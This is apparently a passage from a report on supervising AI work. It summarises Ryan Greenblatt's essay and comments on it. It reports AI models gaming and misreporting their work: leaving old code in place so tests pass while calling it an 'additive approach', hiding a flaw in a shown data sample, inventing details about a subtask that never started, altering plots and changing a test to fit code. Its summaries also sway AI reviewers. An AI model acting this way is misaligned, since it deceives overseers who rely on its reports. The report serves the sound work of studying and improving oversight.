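In the April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes similar problems in everyday use. Greenblatt reports, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that models often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and stop before they have finished. These problems were most common in large tasks whose results were hard to check.

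In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code. The model described this in its summary as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. A supervisor who read the summary and looked at the tests would have seen nothing wrong.

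In another case, a model built a set of questions that should each have taken several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neat sample and didn't mention the problem. It identified the problem immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

Summaries like these can also mislead an AI reviewer. Greenblatt found that a second model did better when it was told what kind of cheating to look for. A general request for criticism worked less well because the first model's description of its work often persuaded the reviewer.

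These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt doesn't count how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt also acknowledges using AI in an unusual way, with agents working alone for long periods on very difficult tasks. But other sources describe similar behavior. When Schwartz used Claude, it altered plots until they looked right. One commenter on the essay complained that Opus 4.6 blamed failed tests on earlier faults several times a week and almost never checked whether this was true. The agents in *FeatureArc* did much the same.

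In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an employee of an AI company agreed that the behaviour was real and more common than they had thought, but attributed it to simple habits learned in training. In their view, current models don't have a strategy for hiding mistakes and will generally admit them when asked directly, which would make the problem much easier for a supervisor to deal with.

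Greenblatt largely agreed, but was less certain that models never cover up mistakes. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally did. Another commenter described one case, in which a user asked why a subtask was taking so long. The subtask had never started, but the model made up technical details and said checking on it would cause further delay.

Newer models may be better. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. A reader of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* pointed out that Anthropic had already claimed improvements in many of these behaviours for Opus 4.7. Later models still had some of these problems. In the finite element study, for example, agents changed a test to fit their code.

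### Fewer slips, longer explanations and cheap questions

AI work probably contains fewer mechanical errors than human work. This should make supervision easier, but mechanical errors are also the ones readers catch most easily. In the earlier spreadsheet example, an inspector missed about 56 of 100 errors. Without the 23 mechanical errors, the inspector would still have missed about 54 of the remaining 77, and the catch rate would have fallen from 44% to 30%.

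An AI can also explain every step of its work, which few colleagues have time to do. Numbered steps may have helped Virk and Liu's participants notice the untested prices. But Virk and Liu cite research in which explanations, even wrong ones, made people rely more on an AI's advice. An explanation is most useful when it gives the supervisor something to check against the data or the original request.

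The clearest advantage of asking an AI about its work is that it can answer in seconds, and a supervisor can ask the same question about every piece of work. Another reader of Greenblatt's essay argued that employees exaggerate their achievements too, and that correcting an AI may be much easier than changing how an organisation behaves.

Asking the model to describe its work invites another favourable summary, but in Greenblatt's experience, a model asked whether it had completed all the instructions typically answered at once that it had not. A supervisor can also ask the model to list each instruction with the line of code or result that fulfils it. An instruction with nothing beside it may have been skipped, and the supervisor can spot it without being able to read the code.
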